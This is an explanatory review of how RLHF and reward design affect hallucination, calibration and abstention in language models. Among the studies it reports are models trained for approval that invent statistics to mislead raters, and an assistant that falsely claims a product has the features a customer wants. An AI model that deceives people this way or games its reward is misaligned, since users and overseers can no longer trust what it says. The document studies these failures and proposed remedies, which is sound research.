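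| Style of output | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers thought the assertive outputs were the most accurate, while the researchers found the most errors in them. The researchers checked only about 60 outputs per style, so the difference between 20% and 25% is about three outputs. The gap between crowdworkers and researchers is much clearer. The crowdworkers reported more than half as many errors as the researchers in cautious text, but less than a tenth as many in assertive text.

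Other raters gave each output an overall score, which correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues note that this could be partly because good answers tend to sound assertive. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score more than any other fault, and much more than factual errors did. This is a problem for abstention, because a rater who can't tell whether the model could have answered may see an honest "I don't know" as a refusal.

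Letting raters use a search engine may not solve this problem. The instructions already told the crowdworkers to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but they earned 60 pence for each pair of texts, so thorough checking would have lowered their hourly pay. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained raters with better incentives, or combining the judgements of several raters.

### Training a model to win approval

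Better training and incentives for raters don't solve the problem by themselves. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, screened their raters, gave them practice and paid more for correct judgements. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The 35 raters could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

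For question answering, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from different models. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, which was close to how the students judged programs. The table compares people's judgements of the models before and after reinforcement learning.

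| | Questions, specialised reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. With the specialised reward model, raters judged the trained model's answers less accurately than chance. Their effort hadn't dropped, since they used the full three minutes on the questions before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

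Reinforcement learning made the model's invented evidence harder to catch. The model had invented evidence before this training too, but that evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and some of the model's arguments switched sides halfway through. After training, it gave the wrong answer to a question about the effects of redirecting funds to open-access journals and supported that answer with invented economic statistics, which a rater then gave as a reason for agreeing.

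Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. Correctness improved, and the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted rose much less than it did with a reward for human approval. On the question-answering task, the models' arguments became so unconvincing that raters tended to say they were unsure. This suggests that the problem is what developers reward rather than reinforcement learning itself, although rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing in a different way.

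The experiment used fairly small models, with about 7 billion parameters, and gave raters tight time limits. Raters with more time would probably do better, since the benchmark's correct answers come from people who worked without a limit. AI tools might also help, for example by criticising an answer, writing test cases or debating another model in front of the rater. Wen and colleagues note that most studies of such tools hadn't tested them on errors subtle enough to mislead people. The tools can also mislead raters themselves. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Si and colleagues in which people relied too much on AI explanations that were convincing but wrong.

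### When the model doesn't have the fact

In Wen and colleagues' question task, the passage contained the evidence. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the model has no answer. It used a simulated shop where an AI assistant helps a customer who wants a product with a particular feature, such as 5G. The assistant's information about the cheapest product could confirm the feature, rule it out or leave it unspecified. The study compared Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction.

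When the information was missing, the model claimed the feature was present 20.9% of the time before RLHF and 84.5% of the time after. It expressed uncertainty 62.3% of the time before and 9.7% after. This is a clear case of confabulation, because the model fills a gap with the detail the customer hopes for. The model also became more likely to contradict information it had. When the product lacked the feature, false claims that it was present rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

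Liang and colleagues then asked whether the model had lost track of the facts or just stopped reporting them. They put the same point to it as a multiple-choice question and took the probability of its answer as an estimate of its belief. They defined a "Bullshit Index" as

1 − |correlation between estimated belief and stated claim|,

so a value near 0 means that the claims closely track the beliefs, and a value near 1 means that they are almost unrelated. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. The researchers conclude that the model hadn't become confused about the truth so much as uncommitted to reporting it. The evidence for this is indirect, because the "belief" is itself an output, given in response to a differently worded question.

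The shop is also an extreme case, since saying yes nearly always pleases the customer. Unverified claims rose by 55.6% there, but by only 9.4% on a broader set of advice tasks and 4.2% on political questions. RLHF aimed at immediate satisfaction can clearly increase confabulation, but these figures don't give us reason to expect as large an effect in ordinary use as in the shop.

*RLHS* (2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, proposed a remedy in which raters give feedback after seeing a simulation of what would happen if the user followed the advice. A customer who has "bought" the phone and found it has no 5G will rate the assistant differently. In three simulated advice tasks and in experiments with people, users got better outcomes from models trained this way than from models trained on immediate feedback, and satisfaction stayed high. This works when a simulation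 can reveal the consequences of a false claim. It would help much less with the chemist's birthday, because a user could repeat the wrong date for years without anything going wrong.

### What happens to the model's confidence

Post-training can also make a model's confidence less informative, as it did with GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* includes calibration plots from before and after post-training. To make such a plot, researchers group the options in multiple-choice questions by the probability the model gives them, then plot the share of correct options in each group. For a perfectly calibrated model, the points lie on a diagonal line. GPT-4's points were close to this line before post-training and much further from it afterwards.

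The plots cover only multiple-choice questions, where researchers can read the model's confidence directly from the probabilities of the letters A to D. In an ordinary answer, the model can phrase the same claim in many ways and make several claims at once, and the user doesn't see the probabilities. The plots also don't show that GPT-4 gave more wrong answers after post-training. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that, on medical exam questions, GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right 55% of the time. That test, too, was possible only with multiple-choice questions.

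GPT-4's plots combine all the stages of post-training, but *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) separates them. It compares three related versions of Mistral 7B, measuring calibration over the meanings of answers instead of their exact wording. The base model and the supervised fine-tuned version were better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. This fits the theory that next-token training rewards calibration and preference training doesn't. Next-token training uses a proper loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. Preference training lacks this property, which is why a 70% preference became near certainty in the chemist example.

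Developers can also ask a model to state its confidence in words or numbers. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how reward models score answers that include such statements. They added a random confidence score to each of two copies of the same answer, between 0 and 3 for one copy and between 7 and 10 for the other. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when the dataset marked the answer as the worse of a pair.

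Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections. In the first, PPO-M, they fine-tune the reward model to prefer high confidence on answers that people chose and low confidence on answers that people rejected. In the second, PPO-C, they leave the reward model alone and remove the confidence statement before it scores the answer. They then adjust the score:

adjusted reward = *r* + 2 × (*r* − running average of rewards) × (confidence − 0.5).

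When a model gives an answer with a stated confidence of 90%, it gains 0.8 points if the answer scores one point above the average and loses 0.8 if the answer scores one point below. The model therefore does best by stating high confidence only when its answer is likely to score above average.

On a test of common-sense questions, the average gap between Llama 3 8B's stated confidence and its accuracy was 17 percentage points after ordinary PPO, 12 with PPO-M and 5 with PPO-C. Accuracy hardly changed. The improvement on TruthfulQA was smaller, from 43 points with ordinary PPO to 40 with PPO-M and 35 with PPO-C. Leng and colleagues report that ordinary PPO makes calibration worse than supervised fine-tuning alone, but their figures are mixed. When Llama 3 8B answered without writing out its reasoning, PPO reduced the gap on four of the six tests. The evidence that reward models favour confident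 statements is stronger than the evidence that this always makes the trained model less calibrated.

Another option is to correct the model's confidence afterwards without changing its parameters, as *DiCal* (2026) does. The paper warns that better calibration may lead users to put more trust in answers that can still be wrong.

Leng and colleagues say their corrections have the advantage of needing no additional correct answers to learn from. But the corrections therefore depend on how the reward model scores answers. If the reward model gives the chemist's invented birthday an above-average score, PPO-C adds a bonus when the language model states that date with high confidence.

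## Why does rewarding only right answers teach a model to guess?

A confident tone often sways human raters but doesn't affect a program that compares answers with known results. However, the usual reward for short factual questions is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) points out that an answer expressing uncertainty gets the same zero as a wrong one. A model trained with this reward therefore loses nothing by guessing and gains a point if the guess is right.

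### Why abstaining never gives the best score

Suppose a model's best guess at the chemist's birthday has a 10% chance of being right. Under right-or-wrong grading, the guess earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Even a random date earns 1/365 of a point on average. OpenAI's 2025 preprint makes the general observation that abstaining never has the highest expected score, whatever the model believes about a question.

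The proof assumes that the grader gives each possible answer either 0 or 1, gives at least one answer 1, and gives every abstention 0. The model doesn't know which answer earns the point, but the number of plausible answers is finite, and their chances of being correct add up to at least 1. At least one answer therefore has some chance of earning the point, so its expected score is higher than that of "I don't know".

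This argument doesn't depend on how the model works. It also applies to a model that can search the web, because guessing still raises the expected score when the search finds nothing useful. How much it helps depends on the type of question. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes multiple-choice questions, where a blind guess among four options earns 0.25 points on average, from open questions, where guessing raises the score noticeably only if the model has some information about the answer.

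Reinforcement learning turns the difference in scores into changes to the model. Suppose the model writes ten answers to the birthday question: five abstentions, four wrong dates and the right one. Under GRPO, which compares each answer with the rest of its group, the average reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3. The right date gets an advantage of +3, and each of the other nine answers gets −0.33. The update therefore discourages "I don't know" and a wrong date equally. The average advantage across the five dates is +0.33, so the update also pushes the model towards giving dates in general.

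The model learns to guess from questions where guesses are sometimes right, and may then guess on questions it has no chance of getting right. It doesn't learn to guess from those questions, because it learns nothing from a group of answers when none is right.

### What popular benchmarks reward

The same arithmetic applies to the tests developers use to compare finished models. OpenAI's researchers checked how ten influential benchmarks, most of them from public leaderboards, score an abstention.

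| Benchmark | What it tests | How it grades | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | Multiple choice | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | Multiple choice | None |
| MuSR | Reasoning about short stories | Multiple choice | None |
| BBH | Mixed reasoning tasks | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| HLE | Expert-level questions | Multiple choice or match with a reference | None |
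| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Match with a reference | None |
| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | Match with a reference | None |
| IFEval | Following instructions | Checks by a program | None |
| SWE-bench | Repairing software | Software tests | None |
| WildBench | Requests from real users | Score from 1 to 10 by a language model | Partial |

Even WildBench may score "I don't know" lower than a "fair" answer that contains hallucinations. Several of the other benchmarks also use language models as graders, and these sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, so a wrong guess can still earn a point.

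The survey shows how common right-or-wrong grading is, but this grading matters more for some tasks than for others. Users can run a software repair to see whether it works, but they usually can't tell a correct birthday from an invented one.

### Do leaderboards lead developers to train models that guess?

A training reward directly changes a model's parameters, but a leaderboard can affect a model only through its developers' decisions. Evidence that a training reward teaches guessing therefore doesn't show that leaderboards cause hallucinations. OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Kalai and colleagues argue that developers effectively optimise benchmark scores throughout development, when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. Their paper includes no measurement of how often this happens.

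Kalai and colleagues do show that the incentive exists. They gave four leading models the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, with and without a safeguard in which the model answers each question twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The shares of wrong answers in the table follow from the accuracy and penalised scores they report.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
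|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the safeguard removed 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per 100 questions. Most users would probably accept that trade, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models. The experiment doesn't show that any developer has made such a decision.

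There are also reasons to doubt that leaderboards are decisive. All four developers face much the same leaderboards, yet without the safeguard, Claude Opus 4.5 left about a third of the questions unanswered and Gemini 3 Pro only about 1%. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though its accuracy on SimpleQA was two points lower than o4-mini's. A developer could also train a model to abstain by default and instruct it to guess on benchmarks.

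The preprint also cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which found that hallucination benchmarks had not been widely adopted. A developer therefore gets little public credit for a model that abstains when it should. Leaderboards probably add some pressure to guess, but we can't tell from the evidence how much of the problem they explain.

### Training on problems that always have an answer

The evidence about the training reward itself is much better. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small open models with PPO on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. But all the problems had answers, so that reply never earned a reward.

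The researchers then gave the models questions that had no answer and counted how often they replied "I don't know". On unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply 30% of the time before training and 8% after. The rate fell substantially for all four models on all three sets of questions, in some cases by more than 80%.

As a remedy, Shi and colleagues mixed unanswerable problems into the training data and rewarded "I don't know" on those problems only. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to make the problems by altering solvable ones. One original problem is to find the number erased from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting with 1, given that the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The altered version omits "starting with 1", so it has more than one solution. The list could run from 1 to 69 with 7 erased, or from 27 to 44 with 37 erased. A model with the standard training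 assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37, while one trained with the mixture answered "I don't know".

The table compares standard training with training in which unanswerable problems replaced 10% of the data. GSM8K contains school word problems, and AMC 2023 contains 40 harder competition problems.

| Model | "I don't know" on unanswerable word problems | "I don't know" on unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy on GSM8K | Accuracy on AMC 2023 |
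|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

The smallest model's behavior hardly changed until 30% of the training problems were unanswerable. Larger shares of unanswerable problems also reduced accuracy more. When half the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

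The reward explains this trade-off, because "I don't know" earns a point only if the problem has no answer. Its expected reward is therefore the chance that the problem is unanswerable. If the model estimates that chance at 10%, it does best to answer whenever it has more than a 10% chance of being right. Adding unanswerable problems to the mixture raises this threshold.

But this remedy doesn't help with the chemist's birthday. That question has an answer, even if the model never learned it, so "I don't know" would still earn no reward. The training teaches a model to spot defective questions, which is different from spotting gaps in its own knowledge. Shi and colleagues argue that the models did learn to recognise the limits of their knowledge, because they also abstained on factual questions. But those were questions nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. The study didn't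 include ordinary factual questions, so we can't tell whether the models started declining many of those too.

The training data were also imperfect. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the problems o3-mini had altered and judged about 87% of the alterations correct, so some of the training probably rewarded models for giving up on problems they could have solved.

### Do reasoning models abstain less?

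*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested a much wider range of questions. It combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions with false premises, outdated information or missing details. One question is how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but the dog's weight is missing. A language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and its judgments were 88% accurate on a sample that people had labelled.

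They tested 20 models and compared two that write out their reasoning with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained on unanswerable questions 24% less often on average. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, where the reasoning models were otherwise more accurate. Size didn't help much either. Llama 3.1 abstained about as well with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion.

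The 24% figure is weaker evidence about rewards than it seems, because the two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, learned to reason by imitating examples from other models, not through their own reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 provides more useful evidence because its developers published a copy of the model after each stage of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO improved abstention on most kinds of question, though not on those with missing details. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, made abstention worse, which fits the results of Shi and colleagues.

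Letting models reason for longer didn't solve the problem. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's reasoning limit in steps from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and got worse on another. They saw the same trend with DeepSeek R1 Distill and mixed results with OpenAI's o1.

The models often wrote about their doubts while reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain. But a developer can't treat every written doubt as an abstention. When Kirichenko and colleagues included the reasoning in their scoring, they got more false alarms, especially from s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work.

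### Why did o3 hallucinate more than o1?

These findings came out soon after a much-discussed result from OpenAI's own reasoning models. OpenAI (2025) compared o3 and o4-mini with the earlier o1 in the newer models' system card, using SimpleQA and PersonQA, an internal set of questions about people.

| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |
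| SimpleQA accuracy | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA hallucination rate | 44% | 51% | 79% |

On PersonQA, o3 hallucinated twice as often as o1 but also gave more right answers. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both true and false. The numbers fit this explanation if both rates are shares of all questions, as they are in OpenAI's later figures. In that case, o1 answered about 63 of every 100 questions and o3 about 92, with 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones.

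These results look like those of a model that answers when it is less sure, which a right-or-wrong reward would encourage. But they don't establish that the reward was the cause, and OpenAI wrote that the results needed more research. We also can't tell from the totals whether o3 did worse on the questions that o1 answered. Willison (2025), a software developer, noted how little OpenAI had disclosed about PersonQA and doubted that the result justified dozens of headlines.

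Missing knowledge is a better explanation for o4-mini. OpenAI expected it to do worse because smaller models know less about the world, and better reasoning doesn't supply the missing facts. Missing knowledge can't fully explain o3's results, because o3 got more questions right than o1.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that errors may accumulate over a long chain of reasoning, as each mistake becomes the basis for the next step. This could well happen in individual answers, but it is a less convincing explanation for the difference between o1 and o3, because o1 also reasoned at length. In their experiments, models that still wrote out their reasoning hallucinated far less after training that gave some credit for declining to answer.

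### When does thinking longer help?

Reasoning helps most when the question already contains the information needed to answer it, as when DeepSeek-R1 spelled out DEEPSEEK to count the Ds. Arithmetic works the same way. To multiply 17 by 24, a model can write 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then add them to get 408. Each step follows from what is already written, and the model can check the result by calculating it a different way.

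A model can reason only from the question and what it learned in training. If neither narrows down a person's birthday, several pages of reasoning still leave it with a 1 in 365 chance of guessing correctly. Partial information helps, as when the date of a doctorate points to a birth year of about 1868, but the day and month remain unknown. Other questions, such as what a securely encrypted message says, contain all the necessary information but would take far too long to work out.

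A search engine can supply the birthday if someone has published it. If nobody has, longer thinking can at most help the model detect that it lacks the answer. Whether it then outputs "I don't know" depends on what its training rewarded.

### Have later models reversed the trend?

A model can learn to reason without answering everything. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini, for example, abstained on about half of the SimpleQA questions. The larger GPT-5 improved less. In the 2026 tests by Kalai and colleagues, it got 49% of SimpleQA questions right and 44% wrong, only slightly better than o3 and about the same as o1. The tests used different settings, so small differences between their results don't mean much.

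Hallucination rates from spring 2026 differ widely between developers. The website Live in the Future lists rates on AA-Omniscience of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Each rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't answer correctly, with abstentions making up the rest. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of all questions correctly and about 37% wrongly, so it rarely abstained when it lacked the answer. All three models can reason at length before they answer, so reasoning alone doesn't explain why one guesses so much more than another. The differences may come from the rewards, but they could also come from other parts of the training.

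## What reward makes a model answer when it knows and abstain when it does not?

The simplest way to stop a reward from encouraging guesses is to score a wrong answer lower than an abstention. The size of this penalty then determines how confident the model should be before it answers, assuming that it maximises its expected reward. Models in training don't always do so, and some have responded to a penalty by abstaining on nearly every question.

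### The threshold rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ points. If the model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

*p* − λ(1 − *p*).

This is positive when *p* exceeds λ/(1 + λ). A developer who wants answers only above a confidence of *t* can therefore set the penalty λ to *t*/(1 − *t*), which makes the threshold equal *t*. The rule goes back to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on the trade-off between errors and rejections.

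The table applies it to two questions about the chemist. In the first, the model has a birthday in mind with a 10% chance of being right. In the second, it has inferred the birth year from the date of a doctorate, with an 80% chance of being right.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for an error | Average score for the birthday | Average score for the birth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.8 |
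| 0.5 | 1 | −0.8 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.6 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.0 | −1.0 |

With a penalty of 1 or 3, the model does best to withhold the birthday and give the year. The score is the same whether the model remembered the year or inferred it. With a penalty of 9, the model should withhold a sound inference as well.

OpenAI's 2025 preprint proposes stating the confidence threshold and the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions for each benchmark question. (It gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.) If the instructions omit the threshold, a model that answers readily will score best under a small penalty, and one that often abstains will score best under a large penalty. If they include it, a single model can score best at every threshold by adjusting how confident it must be before it answers.

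The preprint calls a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers when its chance of being right is above the stated threshold and abstains when the chance is below it. The preprint's wording reverses the condition for abstaining, but its formula makes the intended meaning clear. Researchers can test for behavioural calibration by comparing right and wrong answers at several thresholds, without asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

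### What one group of answers teaches

The most common version in training is the ternary reward, which gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering then scores higher on average than abstaining only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

Suppose a model trained with GRPO writes eight responses to one question, of which two are right, four are wrong and two abstain. The average reward is 0.25 under right-or-wrong grading and −0.25 under the ternary reward. Subtracting the average from each response's reward gives its advantage, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

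| Answers | Right-or-wrong reward | Advantage | Ternary reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two right | 1 | +0.75 | +1 | +1.25 |
| Four wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.75 |
| Two abstentions | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |

Only the ternary reward treats abstentions and errors differently. It encourages abstentions here, as it should, because only a third of the model's attempts were right. If four attempts had been right and two wrong, the average reward would have been +0.25 and abstentions would have had an advantage of −0.25.

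The ternary reward still provides no training signal when all the answers in a group get the same reward. If the model abstains all eight times, every advantage is 0, so the update does not make it more likely to answer, even if it could have answered correctly.

### Fewer wrong answers, and some right ones lost

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the two rewards on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They trained the models with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. In some runs, the models also received documents from a search. A larger language model judged the answers. The table shows right and wrong answers per 100 questions, averaged over the four sets. The rest were abstentions.

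| Model | Before training (right / wrong) | Right-or-wrong reward | Ternary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with search | 38 / 54 | 52 / 48 | 44 / 19 |
| Llama, without search | 32 / 53 | 37 / 63 | 31 / 21 |
| Qwen, with search | 39 / 46 | 48 / 50 | 38 / 15 |
| Qwen, without search | 23 / 61 | 29 / 71 | 19 / 13 |

The paper's headline figure, a 28.9% reduction in hallucinations, comes from the first row, where wrong answers fell from 47.7 to 18.8 per 100. That is a drop of 28.9 percentage points, or about 60% of the wrong answers. There were also between 6 and 10 fewer right answers per 100 than with the right-or-wrong reward. For most uses, the drop in wrong answers is worth the loss of right ones.

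The ternary reward worked much better with online training, in which the model learns from its own current answers, than with DPO on a fixed set of pairs. With search, DPO left Llama's average hallucination rate at 51%. Repeating DPO with fresh pairs lowered it to 32% after three rounds, but a fourth round raised it to 43%.

The judge mattered as much as the reward. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model judge with a program that checked for exact matches, the trained model gave wrong answers to only 3.6% of CRAG questions, but the scores they report imply that it gave almost no right answers either. An exact match fails if the reference answer is "12 June 1868" and the model writes "June 12, 1868". Nearly every answer counted as an error, so the model learned that abstaining was the best policy.

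### How much should "I don't know" be worth?

A developer can change the reward for abstaining instead of the penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention *r*, the confidence threshold for answering is (1 + *r*)/2. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested four values of *r* on two small models, using medical exam questions with four options and an added "I don't know". The table gives right answers, wrong answers and abstentions as percentages.

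| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The threshold explains much of this pattern. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so abstaining offers no advantage at a threshold of 25%, and neither model abstained there. Before training and without the extra option, Granite got 47% of the questions right and Qwen 68%. Granite stopped answering most questions once the threshold rose above its average accuracy, while Qwen, whose average was above all four thresholds, never did. The test set had only about 100 questions, so any of these percentages could easily be off by several points.

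The same method failed on open-ended mathematics problems. The untrained Granite almost never wrote "I don't know" there, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward. The trained model got 66% right and 34% wrong, and never abstained. Jha and colleagues then tried fine-tuning the model before reinforcement learning, on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". This version got 35% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. They present this as halving the untrained model's errors while lowering accuracy by about 10 points. Compared with the version that never abstained, though, it gave 8 fewer wrong answers per 100 problems and 31 fewer right ones.

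### Why a penalty can silence a model

Granite's complete abstention is an extreme form of over-abstention. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, saw over-abstention with the standard ternary reward when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. Abstention rose quickly and accuracy fell at all three batch sizes they tried. At the smallest batch size, 64, the model soon abstained on every question and stopped learning.

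They traced this "abstention trap" to groups that contain wrong answers and abstentions but no right answers. If a group has seven wrong answers and one abstention, the average reward is −0.875, so the abstention gets an advantage of +0.875 before scaling. Such groups are common early in training, and they all push the model towards abstaining. Only groups with right answers can push the other way, and right answers are rarer at that stage.

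This doesn't yet explain why a model would stop answering questions that it gets right. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, offer an explanation. They describe the decision to answer with a number *v*, such that the probability of answering is σ(*v*), with σ as in the reward-model formula. Training on a question then changes *v* in proportion to

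σ(*v*) × (1 − σ(*v*)) × [average score for answering − β(*v* − *v*₀)],

where *v*₀ is the value before training and the β term comes from the KL penalty. If every question had its own *v*, the penalty would work as intended for a small β, because *v* would rise on questions where answering pays and fall on the others. But a network uses many of the same parameters for all questions. If answering everything loses points on average, the push to abstain on the hard questions also lowers *v* on the easy ones.

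The first two factors then make the change hard to undo. Their product is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 at 0.01%. This product multiplies the KL term as well as the reward, so the penalty meant to keep the model near its starting point weakens just when it is needed. A developer might not notice the problem from the training curve, because the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero as the model stops answering.

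Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 1.5B with short factual questions, mixed so that answering all of them would lose points. They tracked 500 separate questions that the model answered reliably. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering fell from nearly 100% to below 1%. When they forced the model to answer, it still got 94% to 97% right, so it hadn't lost the facts. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from only the low-accuracy questions, and the median stayed at 100%. All three repetitions gave the same result.

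A single run with the 7B version collapsed just as fast, answered almost no questions for about 6,000 steps, and then recovered. In these experiments, the model had to choose between answering and refusing with its first token, so it is unclear how far the result extends to refusals in free text.

GRPO can cancel the effect of a larger penalty because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a correct answer scores +1, an abstention 0 and an error −9, and a group contains seven abstentions and one attempt. After scaling, the attempt's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong. The penalty of 9 therefore acts like a penalty of 1, and the confidence threshold for answering drops from 90% to 50%. On questions that a model rarely attempts, training can therefore encourage answers that the developer meant to discourage.

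TruthRL used a penalty of 1 and didn't collapse, which the analysis has to account for. Che and colleagues point out that the rescaling does no harm at that value, and suggest that answering everything may not have lost points on TruthRL's training questions. Their suggestion fits the runs with search, where a Llama model that answered practically everything got 60% of the CRAG test questions right. It fits the runs without search less well. In those runs, a model that answered practically everything got only 43% right, yet the one trained with the ternary reward still answered more than half the questions, so average accuracy is probably not the whole explanation.

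### Tying the reward to what the model knows

One solution is to reward abstention only on questions the model can't answer, which can be roughly identified from the answers within a group. Under KARL's reward, if at least one answer in the group is right, right answers get +1, and both errors and abstentions get −1. If none is right, abstentions get +1 and errors −1. In the example with two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, the advantages before scaling are +1.5 for right answers and −0.5 for everything else. Gao and colleagues reassess whether the model can answer the question for every group, so the labels change as the model learns, unlike the fixed labels in R-Tuning.

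KARL also trains in two stages. In the first, half the questions use the right-or-wrong reward, under which a group containing only errors and abstentions has no effect on the model. The other half use KARL's reward, so that the model still abstains sometimes. In the second stage, all the questions use KARL's reward. On NaturalQuestions, KARL gave these percentages of right and wrong answers.

| Model | Before training (right / wrong) | Right-or-wrong reward | Ternary reward | KARL |
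|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39 / 55 | 56 / 44 | 35 / 12 | 43 / 17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23 / 45 | 37 / 63 | 12 / 5 | 26 / 24 |

Models trained with KARL gave more right answers than those trained with the ternary reward, but also more wrong ones, especially with Qwen. They were more accurate than the untrained models but gave 11 to 14 fewer right answers per 100 than models trained with the right-or-wrong reward. KARL's first stage needed its mixture of rewards, because when Llama spent that stage entirely on the right-or-wrong reward, it stopped abstaining and never started again, since there were no abstentions left to reward.

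KARL's test of knowledge can also count lucky guesses as knowledge. If the model has a 10% chance of guessing the chemist's birthday, there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight independent attempts will be right. The question then counts as one the model can answer, and abstaining receives the same −1 as a wrong date. Using a larger group of attempts makes this error more likely.

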